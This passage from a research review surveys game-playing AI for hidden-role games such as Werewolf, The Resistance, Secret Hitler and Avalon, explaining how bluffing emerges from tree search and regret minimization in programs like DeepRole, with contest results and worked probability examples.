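One was self-sacrifice. On the first day there is often no evidence, and a random vote may eliminate the seer or the medium. An ordinary villager can prevent this by offering to be voted out instead. People did so in 29 of the 50 games, though in 22 of these they said only that the village could vote them out without much loss. In 100,000 games from the 2017 contest, only one program used the tactic, in 170 games. It did so only as the bodyguard, and sometimes late in the game, when the village could lose the game by voting out a human.

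Ito and Grimbergen had one copy of Udon always play a villager among other copies of Udon. The village won 79.1% of 1,000 games without the tactic and 84.1% with it. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear whether the gain would carry over to a contest, because a village that already wins 79% of its games is in a far stronger position than the villages of 2015.

The other tactic was for a villager to falsely claim to be the seer and later withdraw the claim. While the claim stands, a werewolf sees two players claiming to be the seer, concludes that one of them is the possessed, and makes no claim of its own. Once the villager withdraws, the village knows who the real seer is. Werewolves did make fewer false claims, but the village's win rate hardly changed, at 79.6% over 500 games.

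Ito and Grimbergen argue that false claims also give liars away. If the seer, the possessed and a werewolf all claim to be the seer, a random vote among the three hits a werewolf one time in three. If the werewolves keep quiet, the village has to search among the 14 players other than the seer, and a random vote hits one of the three werewolves only 21% of the time. By discouraging the lie, the villagers lost the evidence it would have given them. But the experiment had so few games that it could easily have missed a real effect of two or three points. People still think highly of the tactic, and *Towards a Strategic Werewolf AI Based on Expert Strategies in Five-Player Werewolf* (Okada and Ito, 2025) counts it among the sophisticated moves of the five-player game.

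### The negotiation contest of 2019

In 2019 AIWolf opened to international entrants as one of five leagues in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) explains that Werewolf counts as negotiation because a program must work out which players share its interests, avoid the deceivers, and get its allies to agree on a vote.

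Teams submitted 74 programs, and the organisers disqualified 43 because of bugs. All 15 finalists came from Japanese institutions, which the organisers took as a sign that the contest needed better English documentation. Most finalists had built on the source code of earlier winners. One, Fisherman, contained three former winners and learned during play which to use. Five finalists, including the overall winner, Takeda, used machine learning to estimate which side the other players were on, while nine relied on hand-written rules.

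Takeda won 60% of its games overall and 68% as a villager. If the 68% applies to all the village roles, Takeda won only about 38% on the werewolves' side. A single program has little influence on which side wins, so these figures mostly reflect the whole field. They suggest that villages were now winning well over half of their games, up from an estimated 35% or so in 2015, and that detection had improved faster than deception. *Werewolf Game Agent Using Q-learning and Estimation of Role* also takes the low win rate of werewolves in the contests as its starting point, and it trains its agent only for that role.

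The winning programs made little use of "because" and the other new operators in the contest language. Aydoğan and colleagues concluded that the best programs were stuck in a "wait and detect" strategy, in which they estimated the other players' roles from what those players said, voted accordingly, and communicated very little themselves.

### Strategies that go round in circles

In *Analysis of Three Player's Werewolf Game with Evolutionary Computation*, Osawa, Wang and Satoh (2017) looked for a best way to lie and a best way to judge claims in the smallest possible game, which has a villager, a werewolf and a seer who knows from the start who the werewolf is. Each player makes one statement and then votes. The village wins if the villager and the seer both vote for the werewolf. The werewolf wins only if it and the villager both vote for the seer, so it has to find out which of the two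 is the seer. If all three players get one vote, the game is a draw.

Osawa and colleagues evolved ten agents for each role over 1,500 generations. In each generation, they removed the least successful agent, bred a replacement from the best two and added random changes. In every run, seers evolved to lie about half the time or more, although the researchers had expected them to be honest. Lying probably helped because the werewolf could learn from an honest report whom to vote for. The village's win rate rose as its seers began to lie, so the lies must have misled the werewolf more than the villager. The win rate later fell back towards 50%, and the strategies kept changing.

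Tamai (2020), in *3者間人狼における他者の投票行動を考慮した戦略の検討*, reached a similar result by reasoning instead of evolution. If each player in the three-player game chooses the best vote given how the others are expected to vote, then keeps recalculating as those expectations change, the strategies repeat in a cycle.

A game can have a good strategy even when play cycles endlessly. In rock-paper-scissors, players who always respond to the last move go round in circles, but a player who picks each move with equal probability can't be exploited. In *Applying Monte Carlo CFR to the 5-player Werewolf game*, Kojima, Uchitane and colleagues looked for a strategy using counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm that replays a game many times and shifts towards the actions that would have done better. To make the game small enough, they first used established tactics to reduce the number of situations, so the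 calculation took some of the players' habits as given.

Takeda and Toriumi analysed the contest logs in *Analysis of Strategic Evolution Structure of 5-player Werewolf Based on Simulation* (2021) and found that the programs had grown stronger from one contest to the next. They then simulated how strategies for the five-player game would continue to evolve. No strategy came to dominate, and the strategies kept changing in a periodic pattern, as they had in the first version of the simulation, *Simulation of Strategic Evolution in 5-player Werewolf* (2019).

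The example with two seers shows how such a cycle can arise. While villages expect the possessed to make the false claim, a werewolf can safely claim to be the seer. Once enough werewolves do so, villages learn to vote for claimants, and werewolves do better by not claiming. Most false claims then come from the possessed again, and villages go back to assuming that claimants aren't werewolves. Each new strategy beats the one before it, so programs can improve on their predecessors every year without getting closer to a lie that works against everyone.

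## Tree search and bluffing in The Resistance and Secret Hitler, 2012 to 2020

The AIWolf programs modelled liars using rules written by their programmers, old game logs or millions of practice games. Researchers at the universities of Bradford and York tried to avoid all three by giving their programs only the rules of a game. The programs chose each move during play by simulating thousands of ways the game might continue.

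The method, Monte Carlo tree search, had already brought large advances in computer Go. The program builds a tree of the positions that could follow from the current one by repeating four steps:

1. It follows the tree downwards, choosing moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds that move to the tree.
3. It plays the rest of the game at random.
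4. It records the result at every position it passed through.

When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often. In the first step, it picks the move with the highest value of

average result + k × √(ln N / n),

where n is how often the program has tried the move, N is how often it could have tried it, and k is a constant. The simulated opponents choose their moves by the same formula, each using its own results, so they also play better as the search goes on.

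### Guessing the hidden facts

Ordinary tree search works when everyone can see the whole board. When some facts are hidden, the simplest remedy is determinization, which means guessing those facts and searching as if the guess were true. The bridge program GIB, which plays at the level of human experts, deals the unseen cards at random many times, solves each deal as if all the cards lay face up, and chooses the play with the best total score.

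Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give a one-player example of how guessing hidden information can mislead a program. The player can take a sure reward or gamble on one of two further moves. A hidden fact determines which of these wins and which loses, so the gamble is worth nothing on average. But under either guess about that fact, the program can work out which move wins, so the gamble looks like a certain win and the program takes it.

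They searched a single tree in which each node represents a whole information set instead of a single position. The program makes a new guess before each simulation and allows only moves that are possible under that guess, but pools the results from all guesses in the same tree. In the example, each of the two further moves now wins about half the time, so the program correctly takes the sure reward.

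The single-observer version keeps one tree, from the searching player's point of view, and treats opponents' moves as visible even when they aren't. In The Resistance, for example, it would plan different replies depending on who had secretly played the "fail" card. The multiple-observer version fixes this by keeping a separate tree for each player, so that simulated players respond only to what they could have seen. Cowling and colleagues also tried an intermediate version, which merges moves that look alike to the searching player but must assume that opponents choose among them at random.

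The improvement mattered most in games where players see the least. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty* (Whitehouse, 2014) reports that the multiple-observer version was clearly the best of the three at a form of noughts and crosses in which neither player sees the other's marks. In a *Lord of the Rings* board game with hidden pieces, the three were about equally strong, and the multiple-observer version was competitive with intermediate to expert human players.

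### Why a plain searcher never bluffs

All three versions guess only what the searching player doesn't know. The player knows its own role, so that role is the same in every simulation. The simulated opponents aren't given this information, but the search comes to favor the replies that work against that role, so the opponents end up playing as if they knew it.

Suppose A and E are the spies in a five-player game of The Resistance, which is Avalon without Merlin and the Assassin. A is on the first mission with B, who is loyal. If A plays "fail", the spies get one of the three failed missions they need, but B will know that A did it. If A plays "success", the resistance gains a point and A stays hidden.

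A spy knows everyone's role, so A has no roles to guess, and A and E are the spies in every simulation. The simulated B, C and D soon find that they do better by voting against teams with A or E on them, whichever card A played. Say the spies still manage to sabotage each later mission with probability 0.3. They need two failures in the next four missions if A plays "fail" now, and three if A plays "success". Their chances of winning are

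- after "fail": 1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 35%
- after "success": 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ ≈ 8%

A therefore plays "fail". Holding back costs a point and gains nothing, because the simulated opponents treat A the same either way.

A longer search doesn't help. The three loyal players have a majority, so once they know who the spies are, they can keep them off every team and win. As the simulated opponents approach this level of play, both percentages fall towards zero, and A chooses almost at random between two moves that look hopeless.

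Whitehouse saw signs of this in the noughts and crosses game. Beyond 1.5 seconds per move, the new search algorithms performed worse relative to plain determinization as search time increased, because they often wrongly evaluated the game as already lost. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, found the same leak of hidden information into the simulated opponents. The leak was especially severe in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and a program with a fix for it won a Hanabi competition in 2018.

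### Simulating roles the player does not have

A could guess its own role at random too, but then it could not plan beyond its next move, because the search would model A as forgetting its role after that move. Whitehouse describes a way to avoid this, developed with Cowling and Powley. The three also published a 2015 paper on the subject, *Emergent bluffing and inference with Monte Carlo Tree Search*.

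In this method, A also simulates games in which other pairs of players are the spies. These extra simulations, called self-determinizations, update the opponents' trees but not the tree from which A chooses its move. The simulated B must therefore allow for the possibility that A is loyal, while A still plans as a spy.

This changes the example. B considers six pairs of spies possible at the start, and A belongs to three of them, so B gives A a 1/2 chance of being a spy. A "fail" makes B certain. If a spy in A's place would play "success" with probability s, a "success" lowers B's suspicion to s/(1 + s), which is 1/3 when s is 1/2. Suppose B then goes on approving teams with A on them, and the spies sabotage 60% of later missions instead of 30%. Their chance of winning after "success" is now

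4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ ≈ 48%.

This beats the 35% they get from "fail", so A holds back. But with these numbers, the bluff is worth making only if it raises the rate of later sabotage above about 52%.

A bluff also needs opponents who draw conclusions from what they see, so the researchers gave the loyal players a method of inference. When somebody makes a move, the program checks how often that move came up in its own search under each possible pair of spies. It then updates its belief in each pair:

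new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × share.

Here w is the proportion of all simulations that contained the move, and "share" is the proportion of those simulations in which that pair were the spies. Suppose a loyal player gives one pair a 1/6 probability of being the spies. If 40% of its simulations contained the move, and this pair were the spies in 30% of those, the probability rises to 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 22%. Unlike the AIWolf programs, this one needs no records of how spies usually behave, but its inferences are only as accurate as its simulation of the other players.

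### How often the spies won

Whitehouse tested each combination below in 1,000 five-player games. One version of the search program controlled both spies, and another version controlled the three loyal players.

| Spies' search | Loyal players infer roles | Spies won |
|---|---|---|
| True roles only | No | 71.7% |
| True roles only | Yes | 5.3% |
| Self-determinizations throughout ("pure") | Yes | 10.2% |
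| Self-determinizations, then true roles ("split") | Yes | 11.9% |
| As "split", but opponents' trees frozen in the second half ("two-step") | Yes | 9.0% |
| As "split", with a special rule for the final choice ("bluffing") | Yes | 37.0% |

Plain spies rarely won against opponents that used inference. Self-determinization roughly doubled the spies' win rate, but from a very low level, and the small differences between the pure, split and two-step versions could be due to chance. Spies using self-determinization ran 40,000 simulations per move, twice as many as the plain spies, but this explains little of the gain, because plain spies with 40,000 simulations won only 7.2% of games in a separate test.

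The jump to 37% came from the special rule. The program finds the move that did best in its true role and considers every move whose average result is within one standard deviation of the best. It plays whichever of these it chose most often across all the roles it simulated. Loyal players can only play "success" on a mission, so the rule strongly favours "success" there.

One standard deviation is a wide margin in a game with only wins and losses. In the first version of the example, "success" gave the spies an 8% chance of winning and "fail" gave them 35%, yet "success" would have narrowly qualified. The rule can therefore make the program act innocent even when its search has found no benefit in doing so.

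The bluffing was therefore only partly emergent. With between 5,000 and 200,000 simulations per move, spies with the special rule were much stronger than the rest. The split version overtook them with very large numbers of simulations, which suggests that search alone can produce bluffing if it runs long enough. A million simulations took about ten seconds per move and a gigabyte of memory, which Whitehouse thought might be too much for a commercial game.

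The method also did less well in bigger games. In Scotland Yard, where a team of seekers hunts a hidden fugitive, inference by the seekers cut the fugitive's win rate from 21.8% to 14.3%. The pure and split versions raised it back to about 20%, but the special rule left it at 14.9%. Whitehouse suggests that a fugitive gains more from having many possible hiding places than from pointing the seekers to a wrong one. In Saboteur, a card game with hidden traitors, a player using inference won 54.9% of games, against a baseline of 50%. Because inference helped so little, Whitehouse didn't test bluffing there.

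### Secret Hitler

*Competing in a Complex Hidden Role Game with Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Reinhardt, 2020) applied the single-observer search to Secret Hitler, a board game set in Germany before the Nazis took power. A narrow majority of Liberals faces the Fascists, one of whom is Hitler. In each round, the players elect a president and a chancellor. The president draws three policy cards, secretly discards one and passes two to the chancellor, who secretly discards another and enacts the last. The Liberals win by enacting five Liberal policies or killing Hitler. The Fascists win by enacting six Fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three Fascist policies have been enacted.

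Liars in Secret Hitler can blame the cards, an excuse that spies in The Resistance don't have. The deck holds 11 Fascist and 6 Liberal policies, so the first three cards are all Fascist about 24% of the time, and even a Liberal president and chancellor must then enact a Fascist policy.

Reinhardt ran 10,108 games with between five and ten players, mixing three kinds of program at random. One made random moves. The "Selfish" program also moved at random, except that it always favoured its own party's policies. The search program made 10,000 guesses about the roles and the deck before each move, and took up to 20 seconds. Their win rates were:

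| | Overall | As Liberal | As Fascist | As Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 47.1% | 28.7% | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Selfish | 47.7% | 28.6% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Random | 41.7% | 23.1% | 69.5% | 71.2% |

The search program did no better overall than a program with one simple rule. As Hitler, it did clearly worse than the Selfish program. Reinhardt suspects that the search program avoided Fascist policies because some of them let the president execute a player, and a president playing at random might kill Hitler, but he did not test this.

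These results provide almost no evidence about whether bluffing helps players win Secret Hitler, because none of the programs used past moves to infer which side each player was on. A Selfish Fascist revealed its side with every card, without penalty. Nearly half of the games ended with Hitler's election as chancellor, which careful Liberals would try hard to prevent. Reinhardt expected the Selfish program to do worse against people and suggested trying a variant of DeepRole, the program Serrino and colleagues had used to beat other programs at Avalon.

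### Whether a searched bluff is deception

Deception, as defined for these games, requires a false belief and an advantage to the deceiver, but not conscious intent. Whitehouse's bluffing spies seem to meet this definition. In a set of 250 games, loyal players typically assigned a lower probability to the real pair being the spies when the spies bluffed, and bluffing spies won about seven times as often as those that didn't bluff.

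The spies did more than hide, which would have left other players' beliefs unchanged. When A is a spy, A's "success" card lowers B's suspicion from 1/2 to 1/3. It also passes Sobel's test, because the other card would have left B closer to the truth.

A better objection is that the program never tries to change anyone's beliefs. It counts wins in simulated games, and the special rule picks the move that is most common across roles, whether or not anybody is watching. The rule therefore looks more like a disguise supplied by the programmers than a lie the program worked out. The objection is weaker against the split version, which has no such rule. That version holds back a "fail" card because simulated opponents who were unsure of its role responded in ways that favored it. A plain search gives it no such reason, because the simulated opponents act as if they knew its role.

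The definition also covers cases that hardly seem like bluffing. Plain spies began to win more often once they had over 50,000 simulations per move. Whitehouse tentatively suggests that they rated the game as lost and played randomly, which made their play harder to interpret. If so, the definition counts their play as deception because it misled opponents to the spies' benefit, even though the moves were random. It seems more reasonable to say that a program bluffs only when its choice of move depends on what its opponents don't know. By that standard, the split version can bluff, unlike the plain spies.

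Reinhardt advises against reading intentions into a program's individual moves, because people tend to assume that a program has them. In one of Reinhardt's games, the search program was playing Hitler, drew two Fascist policies and one Liberal, and discarded a Fascist card. The move could not have deceived anyone, since no other program at the table drew conclusions from it, but a person watching might have seen an attempt to look Liberal or a test of the chancellor's loyalty.

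## How DeepRole plays Avalon

Whitehouse's spies held back only because the search also simulated roles they did not have, or because a special rule required it. DeepRole, the Avalon program that Reinhardt suggested adapting, works out at every move how all five players should act in each role they might hold. It then follows the part of that plan that fits its real role.

Serrino and colleagues at MIT and Harvard built DeepRole from a planner and a set of neural networks. The planner uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the method of repeated replays that Kojima and colleagues applied to Werewolf, and searches only a short way ahead. The networks estimate how well each player is likely to do from the point where the planner stops.

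### What carried over from poker

Most of this design comes from DeepStack, a program that beat professional players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Earlier poker programs worked out a complete strategy before play began, which was possible only for a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), this reduced about 10^160 situations to about 10^14 and left the programs with huge weaknesses. The right opponent could beat each of four such programs by more than four times what a player loses by folding every hand. DeepStack instead solves each situation as it comes up, looking a few moves ahead and using a neural network to estimate the rest.

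Avalon breaks several of the assumptions behind this method. Bets in poker are public and only the cards are secret, but Avalon players also make secret moves during the game when they play "success" or "fail". They must also work out which of the four other players are on their side, a problem that doesn't arise in two-player poker. The old shortcut of merging similar moves, such as bets of 104 and 105 chips, doesn't help in Avalon because voting for a team is nothing like voting against it.

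Avalon is also very large. To find a lower bound on its size, Serrino and colleagues counted only the longest possible games, which have five rounds of five proposals each. A proposer can choose 10 different teams. Of the 32 ways five players can vote, 16 reject the team, as must happen to the first four proposals of each round, and 16 approve it, as must happen to the fifth. This gives

(10 × 16)^25

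sequences of proposals and votes, which they put at about 10^56. The product is in fact closer to 10^55, but it leaves out the mission results and what each player privately knows, and these take the number of information sets past 10^56. Chess has about 10^47 positions. Size alone was not the obstacle, though, since DeepStack's version of poker is far larger than Avalon.

Michael Bowling, who helped develop DeepStack, had not expected its ideas to be applied to a hidden-role game so quickly, according to MIT CSAIL's *Bot beats humans in hidden-identity games*.

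### Learning from regret

In this method, regret is the difference between what an action would have earned and what the player actually earned. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. If you play rock and your opponent plays paper, you lose a dollar. Paper would have tied and earned you nothing, which is one dollar better, and scissors would have won a dollar, which is two dollars better. Your regrets for rock, paper and scissors are therefore 0, 1 and 2.

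In the next game you choose each action with a probability proportional to its regret, so you play rock with probability 0, paper with 1/3 and scissors with 2/3. Suppose you play scissors and lose to rock. The new regrets are 1, 2 and 0, and adding them to the old ones gives 1, 3 and 2. You now play rock with probability 1/6, paper with 1/2 and scissors with 1/3.

The strategy can change a lot from one game to the next, but its average over many games stabilizes, so the algorithm returns that average.

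CFR, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), applies this to games with many moves by keeping separate regrets for every information set. DeepRole uses a later variant, CFR+. After each replay, it updates the regret R for every action a at every information set I:

new R(I, a) = max{ old R(I, a) + v(I, a) − v(I), 0 }.

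Here v(I) is the value of the current strategy to the player at I, and v(I, a) is its value if the player always chose a there. Original CFR lets the running total fall below zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time needs many good results before the algorithm tries it again. CFR+ keeps the total from falling below zero, so the algorithm can return to such an action sooner.

The values are "counterfactual", which refers to how the algorithm weights them. For player i,

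v(I) = Σ u(z) × π₋ᵢ(h) × π(h → z),

where the sum runs over every possible ending z that passes through I, and h is the situation within I that leads to it. The payoff at the end is u(z), and π(h → z) is the probability of getting from h to z. The remaining factor, π₋ᵢ(h), is the probability that the deal and the other players' choices would lead to h if player i did everything possible to get there. Leaving out the player's own choices matters because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the algorithm can then keep learning about situations that the player's current strategy rarely enters. A spy who never sabotages the first mission still finds out what sabotage would have been worth.

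### Why the guarantee does not cover Avalon

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies under CFR approach an equilibrium. If both players' average regret is below ε, neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy to another. The bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of replays, so four times as many replays halve it.

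In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. With more players, CFR may fail to find an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy may do badly when the other players follow a different one. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports that CFR came close to equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker but did not converge in Leduc hold'em.

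MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, illustrate the other danger with a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b* and score only if they match. Always choosing *a* or always choosing *b* works well in training against a copy of yourself. But if a player that learned to choose *a* meets one that learned to choose *b*, neither scores.

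Two spies on the same mission must coordinate to play exactly one "fail" card, because one is enough to make the mission fail and two would give away more information. They could agree that the Assassin always sabotages, or that the other spy does, and either convention works well if both spies follow it. But if each spy follows the convention that gives them the job, they play two "fail" cards, and if each leaves it to the other, they play none and the mission succeeds.

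Avalon's two teams have opposite interests, but neither acts like a single player, because its members know different things and cannot confer in private. Carminati and colleagues later found a way to turn the game into a two-player zero-sum one and solved simplified versions exactly, but DeepRole does not use their method. According to a 2019 news story by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, CFR eventually finds a strategy that at worst ties against any opponent. This is true of fair two-player zero-sum games, but no one has proved it for Avalon.

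The method could still play well without a proof. MacQueen and Wright note that self-play programs have outperformed professionals at multiplayer poker without any guarantee. Serrino and colleagues had to test DeepRole against other programs and people to find out how strong it was.

### Working out hidden moves

DeepStack plans on a public tree, in which each branch is something both players see, such as a bet or a new card on the table. One calculation on this tree covers all the hands the players might hold. Avalon's mission cards are played in secret, so a tree of public moves would omit them. Serrino and colleagues therefore built DeepRole's tree from observations instead of moves. Each branch is what a bystander would see: a proposal, the five votes, or the number of "fail" cards.

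The program then works backwards from the observation to the moves. Suppose players 1 and 5 go on the first mission and one "fail" card comes up. For each possible assignment of roles, the program asks who must have played it:

- If one of the two is a spy, that player did, since resistance players have to play "success".
- If neither is a spy, the result is impossible.
- If both are spies, one of them played "fail" and the other "success", but a bystander cannot tell which.

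Serrino and colleagues say that their method works when deduction reveals the hidden moves. Deduction does not reveal them when both players on a two-player mission are spies, and they do not explain how DeepRole handles that case. The gap is probably minor, because only one of the ten possible pairs of spies produces it on any given two-player mission, but three-player missions include both spies more often.

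### From a failed mission to a belief

DeepRole keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible assignment of roles. There are 10 possible pairs of spies. For each pair, any of the three resistance players could be Merlin and either spy could be the Assassin, so there are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 assignments. They start out equally likely.

After a sequence of public events h, the belief in an assignment ρ is

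b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × possible(ρ, h) × π₁ × π₂ × π₃ × π₄ × π₅.

The sign ∝ means that the program scales the results so they add up to 1. The starting belief, b(ρ), is 1/60. Each π is the probability that one player, given the role and knowledge that ρ assigns to them, would have made the moves needed to produce h. These probabilities come from the strategies the planner has calculated. The term "possible" is 0 if the events rule out ρ and 1 otherwise.

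The formula needs the "possible" term because the program calculates each player's probability separately. If players 1 and 5 are both on the resistance, both are certain to play "success", so they could not have made the mission fail. The product can still be well above zero, because neither player did anything unlikely when considered alone. Setting the belief to zero also keeps such impossible deals from distorting the regrets.

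Before the mission, each player belongs to four of the ten possible pairs of spies, so a bystander gives player 1 a 2/5 chance of being a spy. The failed mission rules out the three pairs made up of players 2, 3 and 4. Each pair accounts for six assignments, so this removes 18 and leaves 42. If these remain equally likely, the probability that player 1 is a spy rises to 4/7, because player 1 is in four of the seven remaining pairs. The probability also rises to 4/7 for player 5 and falls to 2/7 for each of the others.

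Players know more than a bystander, but the program does not need a separate belief for each of them. It takes the public belief and keeps only the assignments that fit what each player knows. If player 2 is an ordinary resistance player, five possible pairs of spies remain from player 2's point of view. Player 1 is in three of them, so the probability that player 1 is a spy is 3/5. If player 1 is on the resistance, player 1 knows that player 5 is a spy.

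### What a vote gives away

Votes are weaker evidence than mission results because the rules let any player vote either way. DeepRole accounts for votes through the π terms, and the weight of each vote depends on how probable the program rates that vote for each role.

Suppose the next proposal is to send the three players who stayed at home, 2, 3 and 4. Say the planner's strategy has player 2 approve this team with the following probabilities:

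- 0.9 as a spy, who could then sabotage the mission
- 0.6 as an ordinary resistance player, who does not know whether the team is clean
- 0.9 as Merlin if the team has no spy on it, and 0.2 if it has one

The team is clean only if players 1 and 5 are the two spies, which is one of the seven remaining pairs. Applying the formula to player 2's vote alone gives a bystander these probabilities:

| Player 2 is | Before the vote | After approving | After rejecting |
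|---|---|---|---|
| A spy | 29% | 41% | 8% |
| Merlin | 24% | 13% | 42% |
| An ordinary resistance player | 48% | 46% | 51% |

Rejecting the team makes player 2 look much more loyal, but also much more like Merlin, whom the Assassin is trying to identify. In a real game, the program would update on all five votes at once by multiplying their probabilities.

DeepRole calculates these probabilities itself, without the hand-chosen numbers or game logs that the AIWolf programs use, but it assumes that the other players follow the strategy it has calculated. If someone habitually rejects teams they are not on, the program will treat those votes as evidence about that person's role.

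DeepStack is less exposed to this. It keeps a limit on how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand, rather than a belief about the opponent's cards, and looks for a strategy that stays within those limits. It therefore doesn't have to interpret the opponent's bets. Moravčík and colleagues proved that a version without restrictions on bet sizes comes close to equilibrium if its value estimates are accurate and it runs enough replays, but nobody has proved anything comparable for DeepRole.

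### Forty-five value networks

Even with these additions, CFR cannot run on the whole of Avalon. Serrino and colleagues therefore divided the game into parts, each beginning with a proposal. While the game is undecided, each side has won zero, one or two missions, which makes nine possible scores. Each score can occur with any of the five proposals in a round, so there are 45 parts, each with its own neural network.

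The planner looks ahead from each proposal only as far as the next one. There are 10 possible teams. For each team, 16 voting patterns reject it and another 16 approve it, each of which can lead to a mission with zero, one or two "fail" cards. There are therefore at most 10 × (16 + 16 × 3) = 640 publicly distinguishable outcomes before the next proposal. If an outcome doesn't end the game, a neural network supplies the values that CFR needs there.

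The value of a position in Avalon depends on what the players believe about each other's roles, whereas a chess program can give a position a single score. With one success and one failure, the spies' prospects are good if nobody suspects them and poor if everyone has identified them. The networks therefore take the belief as an input. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why this works, using Kuhn poker, in which each of two players holds one of three cards. If the first player checks, a further search should start from the public check and the probabilities of the cards each player might hold, not from the actual cards. With the position defined this way, search methods built for games like chess also work when information is hidden. Two later game-playing systems, ReBeL and Student of Games, use the same design.

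Each of DeepRole's networks takes 65 numbers as input. Five mark the current proposer, and the other 60 represent the belief. Two layers of 80 units process these inputs. DeepStack's networks were much larger, with seven layers of 500 units.

For each of the 60 assignments, the next layer estimates the probability that the resistance will win if that assignment is the true one. Fixed arithmetic then turns these probabilities into values for the players. In an example from Serrino and colleagues, the network receives a 15% belief that player 1 is Merlin, players 2 and 3 are ordinary resistance players, player 4 is a spy and player 5 is the Assassin, and it estimates a 96% chance that the resistance wins under this assignment. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the assignment is worth 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92 to each resistance player and −0.92 to each spy. Multiplying these values by the 15%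 belief gives 0.138 and −0.138.

The program then adds up these results within each information set. A player can start the game with 15 kinds of private knowledge: one as an ordinary resistance player, six as Merlin, four as a spy and four as the Assassin. For example, player 1's value as a Merlin who sees players 4 and 5 combines two assignments, because Merlin does not know which spy is the Assassin. The network estimates a 55% chance of winning for another assignment in the same example, but that assignment has a belief of zero, so multiplying by the belief removes it from the total.

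This design gives each assignment a single winning probability, so teammates always have the same prospects and opponents have opposite ones. DeepStack's networks estimate the two players' values directly, then adjust them to add up to zero. When Serrino and colleagues added a layer that makes this kind of adjustment to DeepRole, the networks needed more training data and made larger errors on situations they had not seen in training.

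DeepStack can store each player's possible hands separately, but roles in Avalon are closely linked because there are always exactly two spies, so DeepRole keeps one joint belief for the whole table. This joint belief doesn't show how much each player's own choices contributed to it, and CFR requires that information to exclude those choices. The networks therefore produce values that include the player's own probability of reaching that point in the game, and the planner, which tracks that probability, divides it out.

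The 2025 paper *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* describes a program that handles long games without using value networks. When its search gets too deep, the program plays the rest of the game with its previous strategy and uses the result.

### Training from the end of the game

The networks have to learn from correct answers that only CFR can supply, but CFR needs the networks wherever its search stops. Serrino and colleagues solved this problem by starting at the end of the game. When each side has won two missions and the players have rejected four proposals, the fifth proposal is the last. If the players reject it, the spies win. If they approve it, the spies win if the mission fails, and the Assassin's guess decides the game if it succeeds. The planner can calculate this last part without a network.

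The results serve as training data for the network for the fifth proposal at that score. The planner uses this network to solve the fourth proposal, and continues backwards to the game's first proposal.

For each of the 45 networks, Serrino and colleagues generated 120,000 situations, or 5.4 million in all. They had CFR replay each situation 1,500 times and left the first 500 replays out of the average, since early strategies are poor. They trained each network on 90% of its situations and used the rest to check its accuracy. The whole process took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and one graphics processor.

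DeepRole trained on randomly generated situations, without full games or human data. Each situation consisted of a random proposer and a random belief about the players' roles. To create a belief, the program picked failed missions at random, listed the pairs of spies that could have caused them, and gave those pairs random probabilities. It then multiplied these by random probabilities for each player being Merlin.

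Random beliefs include many that would never come up between skilled players, which may help against people who play in unexpected ways. But the method draws the probabilities for Merlin independently of those for the spies, and in a real game the two can be linked. For example, a vote that looks like Merlin's if players 1 and 5 are the spies may look like that of someone who doesn't know the spies if they are not. The networks may therefore be less accurate where such links are strong. Errors can also build up, since each network is trained on answers that depend on the networks trained before it. Serrino and colleagues expected planning during play to help when people led the program into unfamiliar situations.

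### Where the concealment comes from

No part of DeepRole tells it to hide. Concealment arises because the value of a move depends on the belief it leaves behind.

Take the first mission with players 1 and 5 again, and suppose player 1 is a spy. What a bystander concludes from the result depends on how often spies in general play "success" in that position. If both spies use the same probability and choose independently, the chance that a bystander gives to player 1 being a spy, which starts at 40%, becomes:

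| How often spies play "success" | After no "fail" cards | After one "fail" card |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 50% |
| Half the time | 28% | 57% |
| 80% of the time | 36% | 61% |

Suppose that in an early replay the spies always play "fail". A mission without a "fail" card would then completely clear both of its members. A spy may gain more from that trust than from one failed mission. If so, CFR adds to the regret for not playing "success", and the spies play it more often in later replays. But the more often they do so, the less a successful mission lowers suspicion, and the less a spy gains from it. In the bottom row of the table, a successful mission barely lowers suspicion. The two effects balance when the spies bluff by playing "success" some of the time.

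In DeepRole's planner, unlike in a plain tree search, the other players respond only to the public belief and their own private knowledge. When DeepRole is a spy, it still calculates what it would do as an ordinary resistance player, Merlin or the Assassin, because an outside observer has to consider all of these roles. It therefore doesn't need Whitehouse's extra simulations or a special rule.

Moravčík and colleagues quote the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought games were about "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do". DeepRole's calculation is a version of this. Serrino told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that after a two-player mission fails, the program probably won't propose the same team again, because the others will regard it as bad. This applies even when the program is loyal and would be proposing the team sincerely.

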